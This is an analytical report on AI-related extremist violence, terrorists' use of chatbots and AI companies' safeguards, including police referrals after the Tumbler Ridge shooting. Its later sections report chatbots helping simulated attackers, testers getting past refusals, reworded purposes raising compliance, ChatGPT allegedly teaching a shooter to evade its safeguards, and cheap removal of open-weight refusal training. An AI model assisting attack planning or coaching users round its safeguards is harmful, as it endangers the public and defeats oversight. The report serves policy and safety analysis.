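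Thompson's killing had nothing to do with AI, but the public reaction to it may have encouraged other attackers. In an Emerson College poll a week later, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. Some people also welcomed the attack on Altman online. Few of the people who approve of such attacks would commit one themselves, but their approval may matter to a potential attacker who wants to be admired.

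Some accounts of anti-technology violence mention the Zizians, a small group that emerged from Californian circles concerned about the dangers of AI. Prosecutors have charged people associated with the group over killings in California and Vermont, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. The victims were not from the AI industry, so the killings provide little evidence about violence directed at it.

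### Grievance without a culprit

Neither of the alleged April attackers fits neatly into Lubrano's three milieus. Veilleux-Lepage's 2026 theory of AI-related grievance could account for people like them.

He sorts these grievances into three domains. The first is the economic order, where workers lose jobs, a few companies gain most of the wealth, and communities near data centres face higher electricity prices and pressure on water supplies. The second is state and institutional power, where governments fail to regulate AI or use it for surveillance, policing and war. He includes fear of human extinction here because people with that fear doubt that institutions will act in time. The third is social and personal life, where people lose community and identity or suffer direct harm, such as the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in 2024 after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

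People who suffer such harms may find that no identifiable person seems responsible and that everyone involved can point to somebody else. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap. A company may replace a worker with software without anyone singling him out. A program may refuse a benefits claim under rules written months earlier by designers who knew nothing about the claimant.

Courts, regulators and welfare systems could offer a remedy, but they take years to adapt, while AI can spread in months. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the tempo problem. It can lead people to conclude, sometimes correctly, that complaining is useless. Some then direct their anger at whatever makes AI visible, such as an executive, a researcher, a data centre or the councillor who approved it. Very few become violent, and he relies on existing theories of radicalisation to explain why those few do.

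Veilleux-Lepage bases his theory on historical analogies and a few early cases, and says he has not tested it on representative data. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances while only a handful have allegedly acted on them, and answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful, because a condition shared by hundreds of millions cannot identify the few who might become violent. He also counts imagined grievances as well as real ones, so almost any attacker could be said to have one.

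The accountability gap is a weaker explanation for the April cases than it might seem, because the people responsible were easy to identify. Gibson had openly supported the data centre, and Altman runs one of the companies building the technology that the accused allegedly feared. In both cases, the anger was also about something that had not happened yet. A better test would be a case in which someone lost benefits because of an automated decision, could not find out who was responsible, and attacked a convenient substitute.

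Veilleux-Lepage's warehouse example does not provide that test either. In April 2026 a fire at a distribution centre in Ontario, California, caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors allege that a worker started it because of low pay. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that the worker did not mention AI and uses the case only to illustrate what an employee angry about automation might do, so it is not evidence for his theory.

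The idea that people become dangerous when lawful remedies seem unavailable has more support. Veilleux-Lepage points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 machines in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. Violence over machinery seems to have declined as governments later introduced regulation and welfare, although historians dispute the record.

Lundberg finds a modern example in New York, where taxi and ride-hailing drivers faced competition from driverless cars. Their 28,000-member union pressured the state into withdrawing a proposal to allow robotaxis, and the drivers carried out no attacks. Office workers and recent graduates, whose jobs AI now threatens, have few such organisations. Lundberg expects violence to be local and disorganised at first, but worries more about a later stage in which a movement turns scattered complaints into a campaign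 against the whole system, as anarchists did in the late nineteenth century.

Opponents of data centres often have a lawful remedy. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Veilleux-Lepage cites this figure as evidence of the strength of the opposition, and it also suggests that opponents have a good chance of stopping a project without violence. They may lose confidence in lawful opposition if they feel the authorities treat them as a threat. Tech Policy Press reports that American police have begun monitoring local opposition.

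### The attacks on 5G masts

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain destroyed about 90 phone masts after conspiracy theories blamed 5G networks for spreading COVID-19. Similar attacks took place in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. Veilleux-Lepage considers these attacks the closest precedent for what he expects with AI. People attacked a physical object in their own neighbourhood because they believed a distant elite was using it to harm them. They needed no organisation, and social media spread the belief quickly.

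The attacks on phone masts show that people can turn to sabotage over a harm that does not exist. Veilleux-Lepage notes that some of the harm behind grievances against AI is real, and he treats this as a reason for greater concern. It could also make violence less likely, because people have more lawful ways to respond to real harm, provided that those ways work. A family with evidence that a chatbot harmed their child can sue the company, and residents can challenge a data centre's use of water, whereas someone who believes that a mast spreads a virus will not find a court or regulator that agrees.

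The claims about 5G spread during a pandemic, when millions of frightened people were looking for an explanation for the same emergency. Disputes over data centres arise one project at a time, so any violence may be more scattered. But sabotage of technology infrastructure has outlasted the pandemic. The National reports a sharp rise in plots against 5G towers and other such targets in the United States and Canada.

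Researchers interpret the mast attacks differently. Veilleux-Lepage emphasises conspiracy theories about health, whereas Lubrano uses attacks on 5G as an example of how anti-technology violence attracts the far right, especially eco-fascists. Each explanation may be right for some attackers. But analysts cannot infer an arsonist's beliefs from a burned mast alone, and without a suspect or a statement they can easily attribute the attack to the movement they happen to be studying.

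### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. After the attack on Altman's home, some technology leaders blamed hostile rhetoric about AI for the violence. Lundberg sets out a more specific argument that critics of extinction warnings can make, but does not propose that the warnings stop. People angry about a lost job or a local building project want something definite and may stop being angry if they get it, but someone who sincerely believes that a technology will kill everyone may think almost any act is justified to stop it. Similar beliefs have led to violence in some apocalyptic religious movements.

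Veilleux-Lepage adds that an attacker would not need to distort what AI safety researchers write. Their work often describes a catastrophe, explains how it could happen, names the companies responsible and says that governments are failing to prevent it. Kaczynski had to assemble his case partly from fairly obscure academic books, but similar material now appears in US Senate testimony and public statements by the heads of AI companies. According to Veilleux-Lepage, the attacker needs to add only the premise that institutions can no longer help and he must act himself.

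An attacker who hopes to prevent extinction must believe that laws, treaties and protests will all fail, that violence will succeed, and that he has the right to hurt people for it. It is particularly hard to see how attacking one executive would prevent extinction, because his company, its models and its competitors would remain, and the attack would probably discredit other people who give the same warning. Someone can therefore believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that violence would make matters worse, whether or not they also think it is wrong.

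The Verge reports that groups opposed to rapid AI development denounced the violence at Altman's home, and that most protests against AI, including hunger strikes aimed at AI companies, have been peaceful. These condemnations do not fully answer the critics, because a peaceful movement cannot control what every reader concludes from its warnings. But groups that keep campaigning for new laws do not share the view that lawful action is pointless, and they offer their supporters an alternative to violence.

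If rhetoric matters, the AI industry bears some responsibility too. Lundberg points out that its leaders now talk about mass unemployment and extinction, which gives these fears a much wider audience. A warning that AI is dangerous can motivate people to seek regulation, but probably less so when executives also call the disruption inevitable, as Veilleux-Lepage complains they do.

The evidence that extinction warnings lead to violence consists mainly of one alleged attack, and the accused's lawyers attribute his behaviour to a mental health crisis. The survey link between fear of technology and support for violence cannot settle the question either. The target also does not fit well with Veilleux-Lepage's theory that attackers who fear extinction will choose targets whose loss would delay AI development. An attack on a famous man's home would do little to delay it, but could attract attention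 and imitators, as Lubrano suggests.

Veilleux-Lepage extends his argument to employees of AI companies who come to believe they have helped build something catastrophic. He argues that Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning leaked secrets because they hoped public knowledge would lead to reform, whereas an employee who thinks there is no time for reform might choose sabotage. No AI researcher or developer is known to have planned or committed such violence. Some employees have resigned over safety, and several have publicly explained why. A company that treated worried staff as potential saboteurs could discourage them from raising concerns internally, which would close a lawful channel whose absence is dangerous according to his theory.

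## How analysts model the threat

Theories of grievance such as Veilleux-Lepage's try to explain why people might turn violent over AI. Other models start with people who already intend harm and assess how much AI would help them. Some of these are checklists for judging whether a tool suits terrorists, and others multiply estimates to project how many attacks might succeed.

### What a tool lets people do

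An affordance is what a thing lets a particular user do. The psychologist James J. Gibson developed the idea to describe animals and their surroundings. A tree, for example, can be a refuge from predators, a source of food or a lookout. Glazzard and colleagues apply the idea to terrorism, distinguishing a tool's features from its affordances, which also depend on who is using it and why. Their example is the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that it could also time bombs cheaply and reliably.

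The design theorist Donald Norman distinguished what a tool appears to offer from what it can do. The Memopark had a hidden affordance, a use that was hard to see. A false affordance is a use that a tool seems to offer but doesn't. Chatbots are prone to false affordances because they can give a bad answer as fluently as a good one, so a plausible list of steps can fall well short of a workable strategy. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, a user of an Islamic State chat server said he had asked it how to "establish the Caliphate". According to CREST, he posted the steps it gave him and called it "smarter than most activists".

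### Capability, availability and effect

Long before generative AI, researchers tried to explain why terrorists choose some tools over others. Clarke and Newman's *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007) argues that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from other crime and that terrorists choose their methods rationally. Their approach comes from situational crime prevention, which *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* describes as changing a setting so that crime takes more effort, carries more risk and brings less reward. Clarke and Newman listed nine qualities that make a weapon attractive, abbreviated as MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin later listed ten qualities of the technologies most useful to violent groups.

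Glazzard and colleagues reduce these 19 qualities to three categories. Capability covers what the technology can do and what users think it can do. Availability is how easily a terrorist can use it. Effect is what it achieves physically and in people's minds, since terrorists are trying to change how people think and feel.

| Category | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, mature, customisable, concealable |
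| Availability | Obtainable, undetectable, uncomplicated, safe | Commercially available, accessible, cheap, simple to use |
| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

The shorter test removes overlaps and suits software better, since it makes little sense to ask whether a chatbot is removable. But nobody has tested either of the original checklists against evidence, so the new categories also rest on judgement. They divide the risk of getting caught between "concealable", under capability, and "undetectable", under availability. A plotter can easily hide a chatbot from his family while leaving a full record with the company that runs it. Glazzard and colleagues mention that using AI may give the authorities warning or evidence, but the test has no separate category for this.

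Translation does well on all three counts. Models translate competently between many languages, often for free. How much a group gains depends on which languages it already publishes in. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Tricia Bacon of American University compares the Somali group al-Shabaab with ISKP. Al-Shabaab already publishes in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, so it has less to gain. ISKP wants to expand and uses AI to reach readers in new languages. Limited internet access also keeps some audiences out of reach. In Chad, only 13% of people used the internet in 2025.

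A recruiting chatbot is easy to obtain, but nobody has shown that one can bring someone into a violent group. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, and thinks even a mediocre developer could turn one into an extremist chatbot. A GNET article examined the evidence for Jonathan Hall's warning about terrorist chatbots, partly because the warning had attracted so much attention and might shape policy. A group that relied on a chatbot to recruit could find that it only seemed suited to the job.

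A novel weapon, such as an engineered disease, could have an enormous effect, but extremists' capability to use one is doubtful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early exercise by the research organisation RAND in which 45 participants planned a biological attack. Teams with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than teams with the internet alone. Newer models are much more helpful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little biology training who used AI matched or outperformed experts on computer-based tasks.

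Computer-based tasks do not test laboratory work, where the earlier trial with novices found no significant benefit. They also leave out the materials and colleagues a terrorist would need. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without developing a serious operational capability. Glazzard and colleagues add that terrorists seldom innovate at the frontiers of knowledge and more often find new uses for ordinary objects, as the IRA did.

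The test helps identify the weak point in a claim about AI, but it cannot rank the dangers because it gives no way to weigh a small, nearly certain effect against an enormous, very unlikely one.

### The floor and the ceiling

The capability floor is the least skill a person needs to carry out an effective attack. If AI lowers it, many unskilled people may become somewhat more dangerous. The ceiling is the most destructive attack that even a capable group could manage. If AI raises it, the main concern is a rare catastrophe.

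CSIS expects a modest rise in competence among low-level attackers, while Bacon's worries about catastrophe concern the most capable ones. She asks what would have happened if Theodore Kaczynski, al-Qaeda in the 1990s, or Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995, had had AI. All three had the intent and some scientific ability, and she stresses that such cases are rare.

CSIS sees a greater danger of mass-casualty attacks from cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* similarly argues that groups with local ties have reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing. But the former Boko Haram members interviewed by Antonia Juelich told her that the leadership had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and that releasing one was controversial but acquiring one was not. Local ties may therefore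 do more to stop a group from using such a weapon than from seeking one for leverage.

If AI lowers the skill needed for an attack, the effect should show up fairly quickly in ordinary cases, with more attempts by untrained people and fewer plots that fail through technical mistakes. To attribute these changes to AI, researchers would also need to show that plotters who used it did better than similar plotters who did not.

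AI could make a catastrophic attack more likely for years without anyone noticing. If it raised the chance to 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no such attack in ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the risk had not risen. Better evidence would come from laboratory trials with current models and from signs of preparation, such as attempts to buy dangerous materials or a violent group recruiting scientists.

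The two dangers also call for different safeguards. For the ceiling, developers can place strict limits on a small number of subjects, and governments can control access to the materials. These measures will inconvenience some legitimate scientists, but most users will not notice them. The floor is harder to protect with such limits because the questions are often ordinary ones about guns, buildings or past attacks. Refusing them all would frustrate hunters, novelists and students, so a company has to look for worrying patterns across a conversation and have people review them.

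Safeguards that work by wasting a plotter's time are also better suited to preventing large-scale attacks than simple ones. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a novice who needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. If he has to spend many extra hours getting round refusals, he may give up. They acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, which is often true of a simple attack.

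### Counting detection with uplift

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the number of people or groups who might attack, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They first estimate the risk without AI so they can compare it with the risk with AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how the quantities interact. Suppose 1,000 people intend to carry out an attack, 10% of them try, and 20% of the attempts succeed. That makes 100 attempts and 20 successful attacks. AI might make attackers more competent, encourage more people to try, or both. Chat logs might also expose a quarter of the attempts before they happen.

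| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | If chat logs expose a quarter of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 20% | 20 | No chat logs |
| AI improves attacks | 100 | 30% | 30 | 22.5 |
| AI encourages attempts | 150 | 20% | 30 | 22.5 |
| AI does both | 150 | 30% | 45 | 33.75 |

An analyst who counted only the help that AI gives attackers would report a 50% increase in successful attacks in either of the middle scenarios, but the increase is 12.5% once detection is included. The authorities would have to expose a third of the attempts to cancel out the 50% increase. Analysts therefore need to estimate detection together with uplift, and count as detections only the plots that the police would not have found anyway.

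The benefit of detection could be smaller than the table suggests, because the quarter of plotters who get caught may not be typical. Careless people are probably more likely both to leave incriminating chats and to fail. If AI improved attacks and all 25 exposed plotters were among the 70 who would have failed anyway, 30 attacks would still succeed. Plotters can also switch to offline models. If half did so and left no records, chat logs would expose only an eighth of the attempts, and 26.25 attacks would succeed.

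Clymer and colleagues use a more detailed formula for the risk from a chatbot, but it largely leaves out detection. They write the risk as *aD∫p(t)f(t)dt*, where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time different plotters are willing to spend. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded chatbot minus the risk without any chatbot. They assume AI does not change the number of attempts, so the formula leaves out any increase in risk from AI encouraging more people to try. They also count a banned account as lost time for the plotter, not as a chance for the police to find him. They call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

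Attempts to use real estimates have gone furthest in cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the four-quantity method to nine scenarios and finds that AI increased the estimated risk in seven. All four quantities contributed, so AI seemed to increase both the number and quality of attacks. The study advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

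The floor and the ceiling are hard to compare because which danger looks worse depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If each ordinary attack in the invented example killed two people, a rise from 20 attacks to 30 would mean 20 more deaths a year. An extra one-in-1,000 annual chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people would add an average of 10 deaths a year, whereas an extra one-in-100 chance would add 100.

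### Familiar methods or rising capability

Sceptics think AI mostly speeds up methods that terrorists already use. Glazzard and colleagues observe that terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but prefer cheap and simple attacks. Attackers turned to knives and vehicles while politicians were warning of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Broekaert and Clarke likewise criticise the assumption that any new tactic a technology makes possible will transform terrorism.

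This history is a good reason for caution, but it offers only limited reassurance about AI. Terrorists may have avoided cyberattacks partly because they lacked the skill, and relatively unskilled hackers have since used chatbots to help steal Mexican government records. Sceptics have also underestimated how readily armed groups would adopt AI. Glazzard and colleagues cite Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, which he attributed to a lack of operational need. Two months after their article appeared, Juelich published interviews describing AI teams in both Boko Haram factions.

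Juelich accepts that most of the gains so far are in efficiency, but thinks small gains can accumulate until a group solves a problem it had been unable to solve before. Her example is the use of armed drones by the faction aligned with Islamic State. The faction had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help, but former members said specific answers from AI finally let them master the technique. Armed drones were already used in warfare when this group first acquired the capability, and she argues that analysts who look only for things no one has done before set the bar for concern too high.

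Bacon estimates, without measurements, that the improvements are 5% or 10% in some activities and perhaps 20% at most. In the invented example, making attacks 20% more likely to succeed would raise the number of successful attacks from 20 to 24, but if a quarter of the attempts were then exposed, the number would fall to 18, fewer than without AI. Larger gains or poorer detection would reverse that result. Bacon is less sure about groups that form now and build their methods around AI from the start.

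The same episode can support both readings. Juelich says that AI helped fighters learn to use motorcycles to cross defensive trenches that had previously been an obstacle. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The group gained a new ability, but few lone attackers or small cells could bear such losses.

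The recent cases that DW and ICCT describe are weaker grounds for concern than they first appear, because chatbot use was growing among all kinds of people over the same period.

The threat would appear greater if AI use grew faster among plotters than among the general public, and if plotters who used it succeeded more often than similar plotters who did not. Hands-on trials in which novices with a current model clearly outperformed novices with a search engine would also be strong evidence of a greater threat, as would a new group without experts or foreign trainers quickly learning what had taken older groups years. The threat would appear smaller if several such trials found little difference, if recovered chats mostly contained advice that was easy to find elsewhere, and if police regularly used chat logs to find capable plotters before they attacked.

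## What AI companies can do

A company that runs its own chatbot has several chances to stop a user who wants help with violence. It can forbid the use, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. It can also publish what it finds, direct the user to support services and, in the most serious cases, report him to the police. Mistaken refusals affect many more people than mistaken police reports, but they mostly just annoy users, while a mistaken report can lead to someone being jailed.

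### Rules, refusals and filters

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a service, such as plan violence. It lets the company close an account without showing that the user committed a crime, though it cannot stop anyone who ignores it. Staff or software still have to interpret the rules, and they may wrongly penalise a crime novelist whose questions resemble those of a person planning a murder.

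Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that break the company's rules. It works best on requests that are obviously dangerous, and less well on ordinary questions that are worrying only because of something the user said earlier. Refusals also do little to stop a plotter, who can try a competitor's chatbot, and they mainly hinder people with a good reason to ask.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the same facts are available elsewhere online. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the limits cover reconstructions of attacks, how attackers obtained their weapons, and detailed comparisons of the harm they caused. They apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. They would probably cover the alleged Florida State University gunman's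 question about how many victims it takes to get media attention, but also many questions from historians, reporters and bereaved families.

OpenAI also plans to answer questions about weapons more strictly for anyone whose recent chats show warning signs and anyone its software predicts is under 18. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors will lose access to some lawful information. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing how often the prediction is wrong.

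Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it. They can catch harmful text that refusal training lets through, but they can also block harmless text that resembles it. Determined users can get past all of these safeguards, and GAO's testers obtained a plan from each of four chatbots in less than 12 hours.

CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI admitted its safety features were less reliable in long or repeated chats. The safeguards are therefore weaker for someone who confides in a chatbot for months.

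### What outside tests count as a failure

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its *Killer Apps* test with CNN in 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The prompts contained clues about the user's motives, such as racist remarks or incel vocabulary.

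Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of ten chatbots usually helped a would-be attacker. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses and often giving details of a crisis helpline. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

*Killer Apps* judged each answer by what the user had already said. ChatGPT, for example, gave a map of a high school to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. A new pupil could ask for the same map, and the school may well publish it. The study therefore measures whether a chatbot takes account of warning signs more than whether it gives an attacker anything new. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the results as striking but limited in scope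 and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to separate a chatbot that always helps from one that usually refuses, but not to rank those in between.

CCDH concluded that the guardrails exist and that most companies are choosing not to use them. Claude's results support the first claim by showing that a company can build a chatbot that usually responds to warning signs. The second claim is harder to support, because a company that tried but used a poor method would score as badly as one that did not try.

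Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark of 27 models used almost the opposite definition of failure. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that his organisation compared the models' answers with what a competent person could collect from public sources in a comparable time. A response counted as usable help only if it went beyond that, so repeating a published map would not have qualified. A third of responses met this standard. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

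The models warned about the danger but still supplied the content in 15% of responses. Changing only the user's stated purpose, from openly harmful to apparently legitimate, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Better training could reduce that gap but probably not close it, because a company that wants to help genuine researchers has to trust some people whose identity it cannot check.

Protection also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that this is because developers prepared for the questions they expected.

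The averages are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. They also include the two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model received an equal share of the prompts.

The benchmark used single questions, so it could not measure how a model behaves as a user becomes more extreme. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square have designed a test for that. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes simulated users who glorify attacks, build arguments for extremism or justify violence as an answer to a grievance. A panel that includes people who help others leave extremist movements checks whether the scenarios are realistic. AI and human judges then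 score each conversation, with the experts' scores as the standard. A chatbot could fail without revealing any dangerous facts, for example by agreeing that a massacre was understandable.

Windeler and Rice described the method and promised the results for later in 2026. The foundation's test of 11 chatbots, which Jankowicz has reported, probably comes from the same project.

GAO's test of the safeguards was the most demanding, because its staff kept trying after a refusal and then checked whether the resulting plans were viable. It is less useful for comparing companies, because readers cannot tell which product performed worst. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned the four chatbots to its two scenarios and labelled them with letters in the published results.

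None of these tests covers the models that companies released in autumn 2026. *Killer Apps* is a year old, GAO tested in the spring, and Tech Against Terrorism published in July. Newer models may refuse more often, but they also contain more knowledge, so a single failure could do more harm. The tests also mainly examine conversations with the models. An outsider cannot easily test whether a company would call the police, because that would require faking a credible threat.

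### Watching accounts and publishing what turns up

By monitoring accounts, companies can connect questions that look harmless individually. OpenAI's automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review them in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, staff investigate a limited number of potentially serious cases further, assessing the risk against structured criteria. This monitoring reduces privacy for all users, including those whose conversations no person ever reads.

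Monitoring works less well against people who spread their questions over several accounts or companies, as Boko Haram's teams did. Closing an account has limited effect if the user can open another, and the company may then lose track of them. Someone banned by mistake may lose a tool they need for work.

Companies can make a ban more useful by publishing what they learned. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic disclosed a weapons-development cell, which GNET links to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. GNET discusses the cell's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a possible new route to missile proliferation. The case shows that a company can detect an organised weapons project, not only a lone user typing threats, but the cell was able to use the tool before Anthropic found it. Nobody outside the company can tell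 how many similar projects it has missed.

Most threat reports published by AI companies have little to do with terrorism. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel and seemed to have reached only small audiences. Such reports help other companies recognise the same people, but attackers can also read them and learn how others were detected. They are a poor measure of misuse because each company decides what to look for and what to publish. A company that investigates thoroughly may appear to have a worse problem than one that barely looks.

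### Referral to support services

Some users who talk about violence are in distress and have no plan, and a police officer may be the wrong person to send. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Its current rules allow it to contact other people better placed to help in some sensitive cases. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI also promised to take account of the user's country and community when ChatGPT tries to calm a situation. This matters because a helpline in another country may be no use.

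None of the chatbot tests measured whether people call the helplines they are offered, or whether those who call are less likely to become violent. Someone committed to an attack will probably ignore the number. Showing it to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but contacting a user's relative by mistake could expose a secret or alert a person the user is afraid of.

OpenAI is also preparing to let ChatGPT end a conversation when a user keeps returning to the idea of seriously hurting someone. That would remove the risk that ChatGPT agrees with the user, but it could also leave an isolated person with nobody to talk to. The effect would depend largely on whether OpenAI first puts the user in touch with a person.

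### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. According to CCDH, at least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The province has since sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that members of the team recommended contacting the police, but Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has yet tested it.

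OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, later said that the violations had not shown "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a report. The shooter opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT before the attack.

The whistleblowers and O'Leary could both be right, because staff can want to report someone even when the company's rules don't require it. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

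An American journalist published some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). If so, both ChatGPT's refusal training and the company's decision about the police failed.

Reporting the conversations to the police might not have prevented the attack. Officers could have visited the home, asked about weapons or warned the family, but the conversations may not have described a crime, and the attack was still eight months away. Even so, a report would have given someone outside OpenAI a chance to compare the conversations with what teachers, doctors or local police already knew.

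After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police, improve its detection of people who evade its safeguards, and give priority to the most dangerous offenders. Its April rules state that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Altman apologised publicly, but Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges the company never delivered the promised reforms. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has ever held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police.

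The April rules may still not cover a case like this one. OpenAI now commits to notifying the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others, and O'Leary cited the lack of an imminent threat as one reason for not reporting the shooter. Staff can now infer a danger that the user has not stated, but an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent. To catch such cases, the company would have to report some people because the possible harm is grave, even if nothing suggests it will happen soon.

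### How low the threshold should be

If AI companies lowered their threshold for reporting users to the police, they would report more people who were planning attacks, but also many more who were not. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of the plotters and one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 people. Under a strict standard, staff report 72 of the plotters and 500 (1%) of the other flagged users. Under a looser one, they report 81 plotters and 2,500 (5%) of the others.

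Under the looser standard, the company reports nine more plotters to the police, along with 2,000 more people who had no plan. The share of reports that concern a real plotter falls from about one in eight to one in 32. These figures are invented, but any threshold will produce a similar pattern when plotters are this rare. Nine plotters could kill many people, so the extra reports might still be worth making if each led only to a careful phone call. They would be harder to justify if armed officers went to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if the number of weak reports led the police to neglect the serious ones.

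OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many reports led to arrests or charges. OpenAI linked to two news articles to support its claim that the reports are disrupting violent plots.

In one case, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's report may have saved the child's life. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An investigator would need both to tell whether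 he was planning, fantasising or following the chatbot's suggestions.

People may also change what they say to chatbots if they could be reported. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might stop mentioning them, and then nobody could direct him to help. Someone planning an attack could switch to an offline model. These are reasons to involve the police only in serious cases and to have trained people review every report, but an account ban is not the only alternative. A company could also refer some cases to a violence-prevention service that can contact the person without opening a criminal investigation.

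OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country. Knowing how many referrals the police considered justified, and how many people who later attacked someone had been flagged but not referred, would be even more useful. Without both figures, nobody can tell whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low.

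### Models beyond the company's control

All of these measures work only if the company runs the model itself. They do not work for open-weight models, because anyone can remove such a model's refusal training and run it without filters, and the developer has no accounts to close or conversations to report.

Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Hadley cites research that cut the refusal rate of a large model (70 billion parameters) to about 1% for less than $200. He says people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. Removal can make a model less capable and is less certain to work on the largest models.

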